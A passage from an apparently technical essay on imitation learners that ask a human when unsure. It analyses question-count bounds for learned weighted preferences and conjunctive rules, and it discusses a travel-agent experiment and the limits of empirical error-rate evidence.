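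The imitator in Nagarajan and Ravindran's paper learns a list of weights w that represents what a human values. To choose between two actions, it computes the difference x between their features, such as how much each costs, and uses the sign of w·x to predict which the human prefers. If it can't tell, it asks him. It must be right whenever w·x is more than ε away from zero, but may be wrong any number of times when w·x is closer than that, because the two actions are then almost equally good.

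The paper gives an algorithm for one feature whose number of questions is polynomial in 1/ε, even if the human's answers are noisy. It leaves more features to future work, but the conjunctions show that no learner can meet the paper's requirements with polynomially many questions in general. The manager's rule can be written as a weighted sum in which each of his r required conditions has weight c and the constant term is −c(r − ½). The sum is c/2 if all the conditions hold and at most −c/2 if any is unmet. The paper limits the total size of the weights to 1, but c/2 can still be at least 1/79 for up to twenty conditions.

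If ε = 1/80, no form is a close call, and the imitator may again need about a million questions. With n conditions, setting ε to 1/(4n) has the same effect, so 1/ε grows only in proportion to n, while the number of questions the imitator may need grows exponentially.

### How much the worst case matters

The worst case may be a poor guide to how an imitator performs in practice. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that their worst case can be avoided in some settings. It arises when many models agree with the true one almost all the time and each goes wrong at a different moment. If the human first acts alone for a while, and a large share of the models predict his actions badly, the weight on the true model grows exponentially.

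In the travel agent experiment, the agent has three clients, and each recommendation consists of four yes/no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and choice, the chance of a "yes" is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3^12 = 531,441 possible models of her. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, an average run called for about 12,300 recommendations, and the imitator asked the agent about 487 of them, or about 4%. A client would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes, but none quit.

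With equal starting weights, the theorem's bound for this example is about 2 × 10^50, but the sum it limits can't exceed 32,768, so the bound is useless here. The imitator still worked well, but the example is favorable because each of the agent's recommendations gives evidence about four of the twelve unknown probabilities.

The twenty conditions can also be easy to learn. Suppose each condition holds on 90% of requests, independently of the others, and the manager requires two of them. An imitator that is never wrong then asks fewer than 30 questions on average, however many requests arrive.

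Each time the imitator asks about a request and the manager approves it, the answer rules out at least one of the 18 unnecessary conditions, so this happens at most 18 times. Ruling out all 18 takes about 34 approved requests on average, and only about eight refused requests arrive in that time. After that, the imitator needs at most three more questions. Even if the manager requires all twenty conditions, the average is below 235.

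The imitator doesn't have to know in advance that the requests will be this easy. If they become harder, it asks more questions, but its answers remain correct as long as the manager's rule is on its list. A designer can therefore run it and see how many questions it asks. The worst-case bound means that the questions could take up a lot of the manager's time, not that the imitator is unsafe.

With the same friendly requests, an imitator that has to allow for one exception asks about every new form. In a million requests, that comes to about 30,000 questions, compared with fewer than 30 for an imitator that doesn't have to allow for any. Some offices could accept being asked about 3% of requests, but the imitator could still get a second exception wrong.

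Cohen and colleagues also point to experiments in which imitators ask for help when they expect to make an error or when several learned models disagree. These imitators learned from few labels with limited losses, but their environments restarted after a failure. Such results are a different kind of evidence from a KWIK guarantee. If an imitator handles 10,000 random cases without an error, one can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar cases is below 0.03%. That still allows up to 300 wrong acts in a million cases, and it doesn't bound the error rate on other kinds of cases.
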